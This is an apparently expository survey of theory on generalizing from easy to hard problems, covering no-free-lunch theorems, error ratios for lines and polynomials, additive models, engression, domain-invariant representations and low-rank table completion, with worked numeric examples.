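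With finitely many problems, the proof only requires counting. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a learner that has seen the answers to m of n problems, each with k possible answers. Exactly k^(n−m) labelings of the n problems fit what it has seen. For any unseen problem, each of the k answers is correct in k^(n−m−1) of those labelings, so whatever the learner predicts is right in exactly 1/k of them.

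Suppose each problem is a string of three bits, so there are eight problems and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them "yes" or "no". A problem is easy if its third bit is 0 and hard if it is 1. The four easy problems are labeled "yes" exactly when the first bit is 1. One rule that fits these labels, f, outputs "yes" when the first bit is 1. Another, g, outputs "yes" when the first and third bits differ.

| First two bits | Easy label (third bit 0) | Hard answer by f (third bit 1) | Hard answer by g (third bit 1) |
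|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | No | No | Yes |
| 01 | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 11 | Yes | Yes | No |

There are 2⁴ = 16 labelings that fit the four easy labels, because each of the four hard problems can have either answer. If the learner predicts the answers in the f column, it makes no mistakes under one of these labelings, one mistake under four, two under six, three under four, and four under one. The average is two mistakes on four problems, the same as random guessing. Any other set of predictions gives the same counts. The one labeling under which f gets all four hard problems wrong is g, so the two-rule argument is one of the cases in this average.

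### Hard problems with extra dimensions

The third bit of the cube never varies in the easy problems. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) based a theory of problem size on this fact in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*. They represent a sum of two n-digit numbers as n pairs of digits, so longer sums have more dimensions. Training on short sums and testing on longer ones then means training on a low-dimensional part of the space and testing on the whole space.

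A no-free-lunch theorem compares two predictors, c₁ and c₂, that agree on every low-dimensional problem. It shows that their expected losses on test problems drawn from the larger space have the same total when summed over all labelings that agree with both predictors on the low-dimensional problems. The proof splits the test problems into two groups. Both predictors are correct on the low-dimensional problems, and their average losses on the rest are equal by Wolpert's theorem.

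The theorem holds only for certain loss functions, because Wolpert's theorem does. It fails for squared error, for example. Suppose the answers are 0 or 1 and all labelings are equally likely. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 then has a squared error of 0.25, while one that outputs only 0s and 1s has an average squared error of 0.5. The first predictor does better, although neither has learned anything about the hard problems.

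The proof uses only the fact that some test problems are missing from the training space, so it would work equally well if the missing problems had no extra dimensions. The dimensional picture is useful because it identifies what the learner lacks. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear boundary in a plane. If all the training points lie on the horizontal axis, the learner can tell from their labels where the boundary crosses the axis, but not its slope. If the boundary crosses at 1, it can be x + ay = 1 for any a, and the point (0.5, 1) is on the "yes" side if a is at least 0.5 and on the "no" side otherwise. A learner that knows the slope in advance needs only the crossing point, which it can get from the labels on easy problems.

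For addition, the corresponding prior knowledge is that every column follows the same procedure. Chen and colleagues conclude that learners need some such knowledge. They also study which assumptions particular trained models make, and note that having a few long sums in the training data is very different from having none.

### Most labelings have no pattern

The averages in these theorems give every labeling equal weight, and almost all labelings are random noise. A 20-bit cube has 1,048,576 corners and 2^1,048,576 labelings. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000 computer programs shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one labeling in 2^48,576 has a program that short. For nearly all the others, the shortest description is about as long as a complete list of answers, whereas addition can be described in a few lines of code.

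Real problems are not a random draw from this collection. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks' inductive biases suit this structure well. When the true labeling has a short description, a preference for labelings with short descriptions is enough for learning.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object more fundamentally that averaging uniformly over labelings amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all labelings are equally likely, the next answer is a coin flip however many examples the learner has seen, so it is unsurprising that all algorithms do equally badly. They argue that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution and has not done so.

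Wolpert replies that the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool, and that using it in the theorems is not a recommendation to believe in it. He adds that evidence against a uniform distribution does not show which algorithm suits the real one, and that the algorithms again perform equally on average over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the unjustified uniform weighting from labelings to distributions of labelings. Their argument is stronger, since nothing requires averaging over either.

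They accept a weaker claim that needs no average. For any algorithm that takes only data as its input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Their defense of standard methods is that many of them also take a second input, a model. Empirical risk minimization, for example, needs a hypothesis class H. When n training examples come from the same distribution as the test data, its expected risk exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most

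√[ln|H| / (2n)],

whatever that distribution is. For a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is 0.026. An algorithm that deliberately picks the rule with the *most* training errors comes equally close to the worst rule in H. Anyone who has reason to believe that H contains a good rule therefore has reason to prefer minimizing errors to maximizing them.

This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. If all labelings are equally likely and the set of problems is large, the best and worst rules in H both have a risk close to one half, so the two algorithms tie.

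### Why two plausible rules are enough

The defense works for ordinary learning, but its guarantee assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state this and add that the assumption can be relaxed only slightly. The formula therefore does not determine the risk on hard problems.

In the addition example, suppose H contains only ordinary addition and the last-four-digits rule. Both rules make no errors on the short sums, so minimizing the training error does no more to choose between them than maximizing it would. The learner's choice is therefore arbitrary, even though H is specified and contains the true rule.

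This argument holds even if we exclude patternless labelings, since each of the two rules can be written in one line of code. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about curves: the no-free-lunch theorems no longer apply once we assume smoothness, but two smooth curves can still agree throughout the training range and differ beyond it.

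How much the argument matters depends on how plausible each rule is. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the learner gives f probability p and g probability 1 − p, and that they disagree on a share v of hard problems. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of f against g by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two rules. This ratio is 1, so the odds never move. The learner's best option is to go with the likelier rule, and its expected target risk is

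v · min(p, 1 − p).

If g has a probability of one in a million, as the last-four-digits rule might for sums from a school textbook, the expected risk is negligible. The labeling that flips at every point of a line would usually be about as implausible. But for the supervisor who errs only on a fixed 30% of hard questions, predicting the supervisor's answers and predicting the correct ones are both plausible rules. If they are equally plausible, the expected error on hard problems is 15%, however many easy labels the learner has. If the rule that predicts the correct answers is nine times as probable as the other, the expected error is still 3%.

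One might hope to settle the odds by preferring small hypothesis classes, but Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which this fails. A function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is f₁(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. But

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, and it maps 0 to 9. The rule f₁ belongs to a class of 361 straight lines. The rule f₂ belongs to another class of 361 functions, which one gets by adding the fixed terms x³ − 4x² to every line. Both classes are equally small, so a theory that counts rules gives no reason to choose one over the other.

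Experience with earlier problems is not enough by itself either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting to a sequence of learning problems and find that the functions seen so far give no reason to expect one next function over another. The learner therefore needs some preference before seeing any problems. They propose favoring programs that are short relative to the information the learner already has, which would favor f₁ and ordinary addition. This is less reassuring for supervision, because in Christiano and colleagues' Game of Life example, simulating the human takes a shorter program than reporting the truth.

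The other solution is to restrict H so that no two rules in it agree on all the easy problems. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one such result for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. The answers on all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols are enough to identify any automaton with at most q states. A learner that knows the true rule is an automaton with at most 10 states can therefore train on all strings of up to 18 symbols and be right about strings of any length.

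Such a guarantee depends on which problems count as easy. Yang and colleagues prove that for any class of more than two yes-or-no rules on infinitely many problems, and any number M, some set of M training problems fails to identify the true rule. Among any three of the rules, at least two must agree on each problem, because there are only two possible answers. Some pair of the three must therefore agree on infinitely many problems, and M training problems drawn from these cannot distinguish the two rules. The two may differ on only a few of the remaining problems, so a learner that cannot identify the true rule may still have a low error. A guarantee for training on short strings and testing on long ones may therefore not hold for the same class when the training problems are easy theorems and the test problems are hard ones.

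## Function classes that limit how fast errors grow outside the data

Easy data may single out one rule in principle, but a learner with limited or noisy data usually finds only an approximation to it. A practical guarantee therefore has to limit how much a small error on easy problems can grow on hard ones. For predictions that are numbers, Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, measure this growth with the *error ratio*

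τ = max E_T[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E_S[(f(x) − g(x))²] over all pairs f, g in the class.

If the class contains both the true function and the learned one, the learned function's mean squared error on T is at most τ times its mean squared error on S.

Dong and Ma point out that τ equals the largest density ratio if the class contains every bounded function. Such a class includes functions that differ from the truth only where the density ratio is highest. A smaller class may contain no such functions, and τ can then be finite even when easy and hard problems don't overlap. But τ is still infinite for any class that contains both ordinary addition and the last-four-digits rule.

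### From straight lines to cubics

Suppose that easy inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, hard inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the class contains all straight lines. The density ratio is infinite. To find the error ratio, note that the difference between two lines is also a line, and write it as

c₀ + c₁√3(2x − 1).

The constant 1 and the function √3(2x − 1) are uncorrelated on the easy inputs and each has a mean square of 1 there, so the mean squared difference on S is c₀² + c₁². On the hard inputs, 2x − 1 has a mean of 2 and a mean square of 13/3, so the mean squared difference on T is

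c₀² + 4√3 c₀c₁ + 13c₁².

The largest possible ratio of the second expression to the first is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (1, 2√3) and (2√3, 13), which is 7 + 4√3, or about 13.9. Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, prove that this eigenvalue calculation gives the exact worst case for any class built from combinations of finitely many functions. For lines, the worst case is a pair that cross at about x = 0.42, stay close together on the easy inputs, and then move steadily apart.

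The same calculation for more flexible classes gives much larger numbers.

| Class | Error ratio | Largest hard error if the easy error is 0.01 (root mean square) | Average growth of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Straight lines | 13.9 | 0.037 | 7 |
| Quadratics | 254 | 0.16 | 85 |
| Cubics | 5,875 | 0.77 | 1,471 |

A cubic that fits the easy inputs as well as a line does can therefore be about 20 times worse on the hard ones. The error ratio also grows with distance. For lines, it rises from 13.9 to about 50 if the hard inputs lie between 2 and 3 instead.

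The last column comes from Hay and Sharon's model of a typical error, in which the coefficients (c₀ and c₁ for lines) are equally likely to be off in any direction. The expected growth is then the average of the eigenvalues rather than the largest one. This model roughly describes errors caused by random noise in the labels. With n easy labels and noise variance σ², ordinary least squares has an expected squared error on the hard inputs of about 14σ²/n for lines, 255σ²/n for quadratics and 5,884σ²/n for cubics. A cubic fit therefore needs about 420 times as much data as a linear fit to do equally well on hard inputs. In all three cases, the error goes to zero as the number of easy labels grows.

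All of this assumes that the truth belongs to the class. If it does not, Dong and Ma show that any f in the class satisfies

hard error ≤ (8τ + 4)ε + 4τ · easy error,

where both errors are mean squared errors and ε is the mean squared error of the best function in the class on an equal mix of easy and hard problems. If ε and the easy error are both 0.0001, the bound is 0.017 for lines and 0.31 for quadratics. A more flexible class usually has a smaller ε but always has at least as large a τ, so flexibility can help or hurt.

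Like the joint error λ, ε depends on the correct answers on the hard inputs. Suppose the true function is x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. The line y = x fits every easy label, but its mean squared error on the hard inputs is 1/3. Easy data can show that the true function is not a line if it curves between 0 and 1, but they cannot show that a function that is linear there stays linear on the hard inputs.

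### Low-degree polynomials in many dimensions

Kalavasis and colleagues prove a similar inequality for polynomials in any number of variables. Suppose that T is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Bell curves and uniform distributions on boxes have this property. Then any two polynomials f and g of degree at most d satisfy

E_T[(f − g)²] ≤ C_d · B^(2d) · E_S[(f − g)²],

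where B is the largest value of S(x)/T(x) and C_d depends only on d.

S(x)/T(x) is the reciprocal of the density ratio. The inequality requires only that no problem is much more common in the source than in the target, so the easy problems don't have to cover the hard ones. If easy inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and hard ones between 0 and 2, T(x)/S(x) is infinite on half of the target, but B is only 2.

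When the supports are disjoint, B is infinite as well. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a third distribution M, which is log-concave and covers both S and T. The factor in the inequality becomes

C_d · max(T/M) · max(S/M)^(2d).

For easy inputs between 0 and 1 and hard ones between 1 and 2, M can be uniform between 0 and 2. Both maxima are then 2, so the factor is C_d · 2^(2d+1). For hard inputs between 2 and 3, M has to cover 0 to 3, and the factor is C_d · 3^(2d+1).

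The proof relies on the fact that a polynomial cannot be close to zero on much of the space unless it is small overall. The squared difference between f and g is a polynomial of degree at most 2d. Let A be its average under M. By a theorem of Carbery and Wright, the probability under M that the squared difference falls below a small fraction of A is also small. We can choose the fraction so that this probability is at most 1/(2·max(S/M)). The probability under S is at most max(S/M) times as large, so it is at most one half. The squared difference therefore exceeds that fraction of A on at least half of the easy problems, so if its average on S is small, A must be small. Its average on T is at most max(T/M) times A, so it must be small too.

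The inequality is very general, but its factor can be far too large. If ten variables each range from 0 to 1 in easy problems and from 0 to 2 in hard ones, then B is 2^10, and for linear functions B² is about a million. The eigenvalue calculation gives a true error ratio of only about 35.

Kalavasis and colleagues also trained a degree-20 polynomial on a rectangle, with labels from a product of two sine waves, and it predicted well for some distance outside the rectangle. A ReLU network, a common type of neural network, failed at the same task. The theorem only partly explains the polynomial's success. Even in one variable, going from [0, 1] to [1, 2], the error ratio for degree-20 polynomials is above 10^28. The polynomial probably did well because the labels had no noise and the function was very smooth, so the fit was extremely precise.

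As with lines, easy data can show that a low-degree polynomial fits badly, but not that a good fit continues beyond that data. The assumption is reasonable for some physical quantities but much less so for the answers to reasoning problems, many of which are not numbers. Such an inequality also does not hold in general for yes-or-no answers, because the threshold where the answer changes may lie outside the range of the easy data.

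### Why the inequality fails on discrete inputs

Suppose each problem is a string of n numbers, each −1 or 1. Hard problems are uniform over all such strings, and easy ones are uniform over the strings that begin with −1. Kalavasis and colleagues consider the function x₁ + 1, where x₁ is the first number in the string. This degree-1 polynomial is zero on every easy problem. On the hard problems it is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so its mean square is 2. Any class that contains both this function and the constant 0 therefore has an infinite error ratio.

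The proof fails for strings of −1s and 1s at the step that uses Carbery and Wright's theorem. A polynomial can be zero wherever x₁ = −1 without being small elsewhere. In continuous space, the points where x₁ = −1 have no volume, but among strings of −1s and 1s they make up half of all inputs.

To rule out such cases, the authors limit the *influence* of each coordinate on the error, which is how much the error varies on average when only that coordinate changes. Let T be uniform over all strings and let S be T restricted to a subset that contains a share p of them. Scale the error f − g so that its variance under T is 1, and let I be the largest influence of any coordinate on it. If

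p ≥ c · d · I^(1/(8d))

for a certain constant c, the mean squared error on T is at most d^(O(d)) · p^(−2d) times the mean squared error on S. The reasoning resembles the central limit theorem. A sum of many small coin flips looks like a bell curve, so a low-degree polynomial in which no single flip matters much behaves almost as it would on continuous inputs.

This condition is very strict. The paper doesn't specify c, but suppose c = 1 and the error is linear. If training freezes one coordinate, p is 1/2 and I can be at most 1/256. Since the influences on a linear error add up to its variance, the error must be spread over at least 256 coordinates. If training freezes ten coordinates, p is 1/1,024 and the error must be spread over more than 10^24 coordinates.

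Easy data also cannot test the condition, because the condition concerns the error on coordinates that may never change in training. In the paper's example, a simple network learns a linear function from data in which one coordinate always equals 1. The network eventually fits the easy data perfectly, but it gives that coordinate a coefficient near zero and makes up the difference with a constant. The inequality does apply early in training, but this is because the network is still wrong about nearly everything, so its errors are spread over many coordinates. If the true function is the sum of 100 coordinates and the network starts near zero, its mean squared error starts at about 100 on both easy and hard problems. It ends at 0 on the easy problems and about 2 on the hard ones. The inequality therefore fails at the end of training, even though the network is far better on hard problems than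 it was at the start.

This matters for difficulty shifts because difficulty is often a discrete size, such as the number of digits, reasoning steps or facts to combine. Limiting the size of the training problems holds constant the coordinates that would describe additional parts, such as the leading digits that are always zero in padded short sums. In reasoning problems, a single coordinate can also have a large effect, as when adding the word "not" to a question reverses its answer.

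A different representation can restore the guarantee. Suppose the learner treats each number in a sum as one continuous quantity and considers only linear functions of the two quantities. When the problems shift from numbers up to 999 to five-digit numbers, the error ratio is about 79,000, which is large but finite. Its square root is about 282, so an error of 0.001 on the easy problems becomes at most 0.28 on the hard ones, and rounding to the nearest whole number would usually give the right answer. But this representation already includes most of the solution to addition, and it is hard to see what the corresponding quantities would be for a proof or a legal argument.

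### Sums of one-variable functions

Dong and Ma allow much more flexible functions but restrict how features combine. In their *additive models*,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k),

each f_i can be any function of its own feature, however irregular. Their example is predicting lightning storms from temperature and rainfall. On the west coast of the United States, the rainy season coincides with the winter cold, while on the east coast the two are less closely linked. Temperatures and rainfall that are each familiar from the west may occur in unfamiliar combinations in the east.

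A small case shows how an additive model handles a new combination. Let each of two features take the values 1 and 2, and let the easy problems be the combinations (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), all equally common. The only hard problem is (2, 1). Additivity then determines its answer:

f(2, 1) = f(2, 2) − f(1, 2) + f(1, 1).

If the three easy predictions are each off by at most e, the hard one is off by at most 3e, and the error ratio is exactly 9. If (1, 2) is removed from the training data, one can add any constant to f₁(1) and subtract it from f₂(1) without changing the two remaining easy predictions. The prediction for (2, 1) shifts by that constant, so the error ratio is infinite, even though both values of both features still occur in training.

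Dong and Ma's theorem for two discrete features therefore needs two conditions. Every feature value that occurs in the hard problems must also occur in the easy ones, and the combinations in the easy problems must link all the values into one connected network. The error ratio is then at most 2/λ₂ times the largest density ratio of any single feature, where λ₂ measures how well connected the network is. In the example with three easy combinations, λ₂ is 0.5 and the largest single-feature ratio is 3, so the bound is 12, fairly close to the true value of 9.

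For continuous features, the authors assume that each feature has the same distribution in the easy and hard problems, and that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional bell curve. With k features, the error ratio is then at most

k / λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix in the *source*. For two features with correlation r, λ_min is 1 − |r|. The bound is 2 if they are uncorrelated, 20 if r = 0.9 and 200 if r = 0.99. If the features are perfectly correlated in the easy data, the learner cannot tell which of them affects the answer, and the bound is infinite. The correlations in the hard data do not enter the formula.

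A third theorem divides the features into two groups and allows any interaction within each group. It requires the joint distribution of each group to stay the same and all the features together to follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The proof does not extend to three or more groups. Netanyahu and colleagues give a guarantee for unseen pairs of factors, which they treat as missing entries in a low-rank matrix.

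Dong and Ma compared an additive model, made of two small neural networks, with a single network that received both groups of features. The two models had almost the same loss on the source (0.00100 and 0.00105), but on the target the additive model's loss was 0.00118 and the single network's was 0.01235. The true function was additive, so the experiment shows how much assuming additivity helps when the assumption is correct, but not how often the assumption is correct.

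Most of these conditions are unusually easy to check. We can compare each feature's distribution between easy and hard problems without labels, and measure how correlated the features are from the easy problems alone. With labels, we can test additivity wherever the training data include all four combinations of two values of one feature with two values of another, because an additive f satisfies f(1, 1) + f(2, 2) = f(1, 2) + f(2, 1), but we cannot test it for combinations that never occur in training.

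The assumptions are less plausible for reasoning problems. If hard problems are larger than easy ones and size is a feature, the distribution of size changes by definition. If hard problems are new combinations of familiar parts, the single-feature condition may hold, but additivity rules out interactions between the parts, which are often what makes the problem hard.

### Ranges instead of single predictions

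Weaker assumptions may still limit the answer to a range. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, its slope on the hard inputs stays between the lowest and highest slopes, m and M, that occur on the easy ones. If the easy inputs end at 1, then for any r > 0

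f(1) + mr ≤ f(1 + r) ≤ f(1) + Mr.

The range has width (M − m)r, so it widens with distance from the data. With several features, the assumption applies to the slope in every direction. Pfister and Bühlmann compute a range from each point in the data and keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

One can make the same assumption about the second derivative, which measures curvature, or about higher ones, and the choice matters a lot. The function x² has slopes between 0 and 2 on [0, 1], so the first-order range at x = 1.5 is from 1 to 2. The true value, 2.25, is outside this range because the function keeps getting steeper. Its second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the second-order range contains only the true value, 2.25. For sin(2πx), the first-order assumption is true, since the slope stays between −2π and 2π. But at x = 1.5 it gives a range from −3.14 to 3.14, which is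 useless because the function's values all lie in [−1, 1].

Pfister and Bühlmann show that, on a bounded domain, functions that satisfy the assumption come arbitrarily close to both limits of the range. A narrower range therefore requires a stronger assumption.

Knowing a range that contains the truth can also help correct a prediction. If the truth lies between 1 and 2, replacing a prediction of 5 with 2 always reduces the error. Hay and Sharon prove a version of this for whole functions. Suppose someone has a trusted function, such as a coarse physical simulation, and knows that its root-mean-square distance from the truth on the hard inputs is at most δ. Moving a fitted function to the nearest function within δ of the trusted one never increases its error on the hard inputs. If δ = 1 and the fitted function moves a distance of 3, its error falls by between 2.6 and 3. The guarantee no longer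 holds if δ is too small, because the correction can then move a good prediction away from the truth.

One can partly test the slope assumption by hiding the hardest of the easy problems, computing ranges for their answers from the rest, and checking how often the ranges contain the right answers. Failure would be evidence against the assumption, but success would support it only if the hard problems continue the same trend. The test also can't check the assumption in directions that never vary in training, because the data contain no slopes in those directions. Answers to reasoning problems usually have no slope, so the assumption is more natural for a quantity that changes gradually with difficulty, such as the average time people need to solve a problem.

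### Learning from noise at the edge of the data

Noise in the labels normally makes learning harder, but it can also carry information about inputs beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compare two ways in which noise η can enter a label Y:

Y = g(x) + η and Y = g(x + η).

When the noise comes after the nonlinear function g, the labels at x = 1 depend on g only through its value at 1. When the noise comes before g, some labels at x = 1 are values of g at other points, such as 1.2 or 1.4.

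Suppose g(x) = x³, easy inputs lie between 0 and 1, and η is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. With the noise inside the function, as in g(x + η), the labels at x = 1 range from 0.5³ = 0.125 to 1.5³ = 3.375. Since g is strictly increasing, a larger η gives a larger label, so ranking the labels at x = 1 also ranks their noise values. The 80th percentile of η is 0.3, so the 80th percentile of the labels at x = 1 is 1.3³, or about 2.2. This is also the median label at x = 1.3, an input the learner has never seen.

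A method that fits only the average label discards this information. *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen's method, trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of labels at each input. The network receives random numbers along with x, so that it can produce many different outputs for the same input. The training loss is, up to a constant factor,

E|Y − Ŷ| − ½ E|Ŷ − Ŷ′|,

where Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two independent outputs for the same input. The first term rewards outputs close to the label and the second rewards variety among the outputs. On average, the loss is lowest when the outputs have the same distribution as the labels.

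More noise lets the method extrapolate further, the reverse of its usual effect. In the example, the labels reveal g only up to x = 1.5. Gaussian noise has no such limit in theory, but with a standard deviation of 0.25, only about 3 in 100,000 labels at x = 1 come from beyond x = 2.

If the noise comes after the function, engression has nothing to learn from at the edge of the data. For quadratic models, Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression then extrapolates with a straight line, while ordinary regression can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. They also report good results on various real datasets and conclude that noise before the nonlinearity is often a suitable assumption. *Progression* (2024), a later method, makes assumptions about how the noise and the inputs are distributed rather than assuming a particular model structure. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of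 rare large values, to describe how labels depend on inputs at the edge of the data.

Easy data can test engression's assumptions better than it can test most of the others. If noise is added to the input before the function is applied, the labels should vary more where the function is steep, whereas noise added to the output gives the same spread everywhere. A learner can also check that the function is increasing within the easy range, but not that it keeps increasing beyond that range.

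The assumptions fit answers to reasoning problems poorly, because a correct answer contains no noise and most answers have no natural order. They are more plausible for forecasting a model's average score from rated difficulty. Scores tend to fall as difficulty rises, and ratings such as the school grades that Kordi and colleagues examined are imprecise, so some problems rated easy are actually hard. The spread of scores on supposedly easy problems might then indicate how the model will do on harder ones, although it would not supply their answers.

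## Hard problems whose features or parts appear in easy ones

Assumptions about function classes limit how a function can behave beyond the easy data. Other assumptions concern the problems themselves. A hard problem can be new as a whole but share features with easy ones. For example, whether the sum of two numbers is even depends only on the last digit of each number, and every pair of last digits occurs among the sums of numbers up to 999. A learner that is trained on those sums and uses only the last digits has therefore seen every pair that occurs in five-digit problems, even though the raw inputs do not overlap.

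### A description that easy and hard problems share

*Beyond Discrepancy* makes this precise with the *Statistical IRM assumption*, named after invariant risk minimization, a method for finding features that let a single classifier be optimal in every environment. A *feature map* φ turns each problem x into a description φ(x). The assumption is that at least one of the learner's candidate maps meets three conditions.

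- **It preserves the source task.** The best rule that uses only φ(x) is as accurate on easy problems as the best rule that uses x, and easy problems with different best labels have descriptions at least some margin ρ apart.
- **It brings target points near source points.** The description of each hard problem lies within ρ/Λ of an easy one, where Λ is a constant greater than 2.
- **It keeps labels consistent.** If the descriptions of an easy and a hard problem are less than ρ/2 apart, the two problems have the same best label.

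A learner that knows such a map can answer each hard problem by majority vote among the easy problems with the nearest descriptions. With enough easy data, these neighbors are all less than ρ/2 away, so their best label is also the right one for the hard problem. The target risk approaches the lowest possible value as the easy data accumulate.

The last-digit map meets all three conditions for the even-or-odd question. If the task is to give the whole sum, a map that keeps the last three digits of each number meets only the first two, because it gives every five-digit problem the same description as a shorter problem with a different answer. Checking the third condition requires answers to hard problems.

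### What it takes to find the right description

*Beyond Discrepancy* uses three pictures to illustrate the search for a map. In each, a problem has two features, and the learner has to decide which one to keep. The table gives a small version of each picture. The correct answer is always "yes" when the second feature is 1 and "no" when it is 0.

| Easy problems and labels | Hard problems | If the learner keeps only the first feature | Data needed to reject the first feature |
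|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) no, (1, 0) no, (0, 1) yes, (1, 1) yes | (5, 0), (5, 1) | It gets half of the easy problems wrong | Easy labels |
| (0, 0) no, (1, 1) yes | (5, 0), (5, 1) | It fits the easy labels, but the hard problems are far from all easy ones | Easy labels and unlabeled hard problems |
| (0, 0) no, (1, 1) yes | (0, 1), (1, 0) | It fits the easy labels, and each hard problem coincides with an easy one | Hard labels |

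In the second row, the first feature might be a question's length. If the longer easy questions happen to have the answer "yes", length predicts the labels of the easy questions, but the hard questions have lengths not found among the easy ones. The learner can reject length for that reason only because it assumes that one of the two features works.

In the third row, the two features give opposite answers to both hard problems, and the data support both features equally. One correct label on a hard problem would be enough to identify the right feature, but a label from a supervisor who relies on the first feature would lead to the wrong choice.

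The general theorems likewise show that easy labels are enough if every candidate map that preserves the source task also meets the other two conditions. If one such map does not, any learner that succeeds from easy labels alone fails on another task whose easy problems are almost identical. On that task, its risk exceeds the lowest possible by more than 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/4, for arbitrarily large samples. Unlabeled hard problems are enough if every map that meets the first two conditions also keeps labels consistent. Otherwise, every learner fails on some labeling of the hard problems that satisfies the assumption.

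When the learner needs labels on hard problems, it uses them only to choose a map. How many it needs depends mainly on how rich the set of maps is. If each map keeps a fixed number of features, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of features available.

Christiano and colleagues' vault example resembles the third row. The description "what a person would conclude from the video" fits the simple scenarios. It takes the same values, such as "safe", in the hard scenarios, so unlabeled hard scenarios give no reason to reject it.

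### Perfect alignment with wrong answers

Methods based on *domain-invariant representations* search for a map automatically. They train a network to minimize

source risk + α · distance between the source and target features,

where α > 0 sets how much alignment matters. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which this objective cannot tell a perfect map from a useless one. Problems are points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The easy ones are uniform over the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the hard ones over the other two. The correct answer is "yes" in the upper half.

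One map keeps the vertical coordinate, and the rule "yes if positive" is right everywhere. Another map keeps the horizontal coordinate. Easy problems in the upper half are always on the left and hard ones are always on the right, so the rule "yes if negative" makes no errors on the easy problems and is always wrong on the hard ones. Under either map, the easy and hard features are both uniform between −1 and 1, so the distance between them is zero. The source risk is also zero, but the target risk is 0 for the first map and 1 for the second.

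In the example, there is a map that aligns the two distributions perfectly and still determines every answer, which is a very strong condition. Johansson and colleagues conclude that even this is not sufficient for any method to adapt consistently. They also prove that applying a map cannot increase the HΔH-divergence or decrease the joint error λ, because the rules that use only φ(x) are a subset of H. In the example, the horizontal map raises λ from 0 to 1.

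Alignment is also stricter than it needs to be. The Statistical IRM assumption requires only that each hard problem have easy ones nearby, while perfect alignment requires every description to be equally common among easy and hard problems. This does harm when the proportions of labels differ. Zhao and colleagues prove that

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

whenever d_labels is at least d_features. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 to 1, between the source and target distributions of labels and of features.

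Suppose 50% of easy programs and 90% of hard ones are flawed. If the features are perfectly aligned, the bound is about 0.07, but a direct argument gives a stronger result. Because the mix of features is the same in both sets, a rule based on those features labels the same share of programs "flawed" in each. A rule that is right on every easy program labels half of them "flawed", so it does the same for half of the hard programs and mislabels at least 40% of the hard set. Such differences in flaw rates are plausible under a difficulty shift, since subtle flaws may be more common in complicated code.

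Zhao and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a domain-invariant network to transfer between datasets of handwritten and street-number digits. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. However, their bound is uninformative when both distributions have the same label proportions. In the square, half the answers are "yes" in both distributions, so the bound is 0, although the two risks sum to 1 under the horizontal map.

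### Filling in a table

Hard problems may also be new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a learner must predict how many items a machine makes during a work shift. The learner has data on machine A for both the short and long shifts, but on machine B for only the short shift.

| | Short shift | Long shift |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 6 | 10 |
| Machine B | 18 | ? |

If output is the machine's speed times the length of the shift, the table has *rank one*, which means each cell is a number for its row times a number for its column. The missing cell is then 18 × 10 / 6 = 30, and the learner can compute it without knowing the speeds or the lengths. Errors in the known cells accumulate, so if each of the three may be off by 10%, the prediction may be off by about 34%.

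The additive models of Dong and Ma fit the same three cells and predict 18 + 10 − 6 = 22 for the fourth. The learner cannot tell from the data whether 22 or 30 is right, or whether machine B overheats on long shifts and makes only 24 items. If it does overheat, the table would have rank two, so each cell would be a sum of two such products, and the three known cells are compatible with any value in the fourth. The learner can test the product rule, like additivity, only where it knows all four cells of a rectangle.

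A rank-one table can also be impossible to complete. If machine A is broken, its output is 0 on both shifts. Machine B's long-shift output then can't be worked out from its short-shift output of 18, because the only machine that ran on the long shift made nothing.

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang study the general version in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023), replacing single cells with blocks of rows and columns. Training covers three of the four blocks, and the answer is an inner product of an unknown function of the row and an unknown function of the column. They also require every feature that affects the missing block to appear in the diagonally opposite block, which corresponds to machine A's short shift in the example. If the whole table has rank r, this opposite block must too.

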